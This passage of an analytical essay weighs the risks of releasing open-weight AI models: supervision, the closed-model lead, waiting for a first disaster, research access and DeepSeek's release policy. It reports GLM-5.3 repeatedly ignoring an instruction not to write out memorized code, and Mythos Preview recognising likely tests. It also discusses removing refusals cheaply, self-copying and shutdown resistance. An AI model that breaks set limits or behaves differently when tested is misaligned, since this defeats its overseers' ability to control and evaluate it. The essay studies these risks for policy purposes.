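According to one argument, downloadable models are risky because developers may have to run very capable models under close supervision, with limited tools, constant monitoring and a way to shut them down. If anyone can download such a model, someone will run it without those precautions, through carelessness, curiosity or a wish to save money. The argument assumes that the model is dangerous without supervision, that a copy with ordinary resources could do lasting damage, and that nobody else could stop it in time.

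Alexander has two replies. First, nobody yet knows how to align AI, so the big companies do not have a safe technology for hobbyists to spoil. Second, if those companies do solve alignment, their models will be about six months ahead of any dangerous open model. That gives the aligned models time to warn people and help them prepare, and Alexander expects defenders to keep the advantage afterward. Alexander finds misuse the more troubling risk from open weights.

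This leaves out a third possibility, which resembles the situation in 2026. A leading model may be poorly aligned but cause little harm because its developer supervises it. In that case the closed models are reasonably safe and the open ones are not, even if they have learned the same goals. Supervision might make attempted break-ins 100 times rarer, as ChatGPT's usual protections could on ExploitGym. If only 1% of hard tasks then went to unsupervised copies, those copies would attempt about as many break-ins as all the supervised ones.

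GLM-5.3 has shown a little of this behavior. In a separate test, Irregular told the model not to write out code it had memorized. The model repeatedly wrote it out anyway and used it to reach the right answers. This is far from seeking power, but it means an operator can't rely on the model to follow a limit just because it is in the instructions. Irregular advised organizations to check how reliably a model follows restrictions before giving it more access, but nobody can make them do so.

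#### How much warning?

The length of closed models' lead depends on the ability and the starting date. On broad benchmarks, the best open model was about three months behind in December. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier at hacking, which fits Alexander's figure. The evidence is less favorable to Alexander's expectation that the lead will stay about the same. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found GLM-5.2 to be four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

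GLM-5.3 provides a rough test of how useful the lead is. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on February 24, which gave the company 182 days' warning before Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights. The public learned of Mythos on April 7 and so had 140 days' warning. During that time, Anthropic and its partners found serious flaws much faster than volunteers could fix them.

The warning arrived and a closed model helped, as Alexander predicts, but people could not act on the warning quickly enough. A more capable model might speed things up by writing and testing the fixes too, but someone would still have to trust and install them. For a danger such as AI that resists shutdown, it is less clear what anyone would do with six months. The leading companies would need to spend the time on defense, but competition gives them a reason to spend much of it on a better model.

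#### Would defenders keep the advantage?

Alexander's confidence seems justified if an AI has to defeat the strongest opponents to take over. The leading developers have better models and far more chips, so one unsupervised copy of an older model would face many copies of a stronger one. This assumes that people give the stronger models enough authority to respond and that those models are aligned. A leading model with bad goals might ignore the danger or exploit it.

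A defender's strength matters less when an attack needs to succeed only once. For example, defenders with better AI still cannot quickly vaccinate everyone against a new disease, so they might keep control of the internet and still be vulnerable to an open model that helped someone spread a pathogen or spread one on its own.

An open-weight model could also spread more easily, because it could download its own weights, while a closed model would first have to steal them from a well-guarded company. Anthropic has warned that AI models may soon be able to copy themselves from one device to another without access to a data center. GLM-5.3 needs expensive hardware, which provides some protection against this, but smaller models keep getting better.

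#### Waiting for the first disaster

Alexander would not ban open weights yet. He argues that governments are more willing to react to disasters than to prepare for them, so campaigning early would use up political support that could go to the risk of AI takeover, where waiting for proof might be fatal. He thinks criminals who use open models will probably cause a visible but limited disaster first. He expects the same with biological weapons, because AI will make attacks twice as effective before it makes them 1,000 times as effective, and most past biological attacks have killed nobody.

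Alexander admits that attacks may be too rare to give this warning. Suppose somebody attempts an attack every two years on average, and models take 18 months to go from the first level to the second. The chance of no attempt in that time is exp(−0.75), or about 47%. If AI makes attempts more frequent, as Alexander expects, that chance would be lower.

The bigger problem is that a release can't be undone. A ban after the first disaster would stop later releases, but everyone would keep the model that caused it, and perhaps some stronger models released during the investigation. Waiting makes sense only if the world can live permanently with the models available on the day of the ban. This is plausible for hacking, since people can keep fixing software, but much less plausible for biology.

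Limits on weights are therefore an exception to the risk claim, though not yet a large one. As far as we know, no downloadable model in 2026 could disempower humanity, so withholding GLM-5.3 would mainly have reduced misuse. If models become dangerous without supervision, withholding their weights will directly reduce the risk from misalignment, unlike closing a few hosted accounts. It would not affect the developer's own use of the model, which comes before any release.

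### Weights for safety research

Open weights also help safety research, because researchers often need a finished model to examine, for example to see how it represents a goal or whether it behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test. Safety research is a much smaller field than capabilities research, so a few more people with good access could make more difference to it.

Outsiders can check what GLM-5.3 does in a way that they cannot check Claude. Anthropic could alter GLM-5.3's weights and measure the result without asking Z.AI. Irregular tested the same files that everyone else had downloaded and published its findings about ignored instructions. METR, by contrast, had to publish its assessment of Anthropic without most of its best evidence.

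Openness also lets many people look for problems and share solutions, as they do with the Linux operating system. But flaws in a neural network are harder to fix than flaws in Linux, where a programmer can often read the faulty lines and correct them for everyone. A neural network's flaw is spread over billions of numbers, and a corrected version does not replace the copies already in use.

Researchers already had GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and many smaller models, so GLM-5.3 probably added little for most experiments. It adds more if the behavior being studied appears only in very capable models. Those models are also the most dangerous to release, so the benefit to research and the risk tend to rise together.

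Researchers can get part of the benefit without a public release. A developer could let approved groups work with the weights on its own machines, where it could still monitor use and withdraw access. Sending the weights to approved researchers, as Meta did with Llama, risks a leak. Vetting also lets a developer exclude its critics. Many experts prefer staged release, in which a model starts closed and becomes more accessible as evidence of its safety accumulates. This keeps the research benefit for most models, as long as the developer is willing to stop partway.

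### DeepSeek's release policy

DeepSeek, whose methods spread widely after 2024, was not known for caution. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave it one of three failing grades for safety, along with xAI in the United States and Mistral in France. In December DeepSeek adopted a policy with risk tiers, a category for loss of control, and a safety margin that a model must meet before release.

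A margin makes particular sense for a developer that publishes weights. On release day it can test only the model it has built, but other people will go on to retrain that model and give it better tools. DeepScaleR's makers showed how much cheap retraining can add in a single subject. A cautious developer would therefore publish only if

measured ability + later improvement + possible measurement error < dangerous level

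Suppose retraining and better tools might add as much ability to a published model as four months of ordinary progress, and tests might misjudge its ability by two months' worth. The developer should then stop publishing models once they are within six months of progress of the dangerous level. A company that develops a major model every six months would have to withhold the last generation before the dangerous one.

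Trained refusals should count for very little in the calculation, because someone might be able to remove them for $1,200. The developer has to measure what the model can do without them, as Anthropic did. Testing for loss of control is harder, because the risk depends on what a model would do as well as what it can do. A model that identifies a situation as a likely test, as Mythos Preview often did, could pass for that reason alone.

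DeepSeek's policy includes loss of control, so it treats releasing a model as a possible source of misalignment risk as well as misuse. This is a reason to doubt that Chinese developers see open weights purely as a way to win customers from closed developers. But the policy's effect depends partly on DeepSeek's competitors. If DeepSeek withholds a model and Moonshot or Z.AI publishes one as good a month later, the policy will have delayed the public release of such a model by only a month.

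The Chinese government could impose a common limit. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* says the government can stop companies from releasing weights, and infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Xi Jinping has since called for better measures to "guard against loss of control," a phrase that can also refer to the state's control over the technology. A Chinese limit would cover most of the strongest downloadable models, and only the Chinese government can enforce it before the weights are public.
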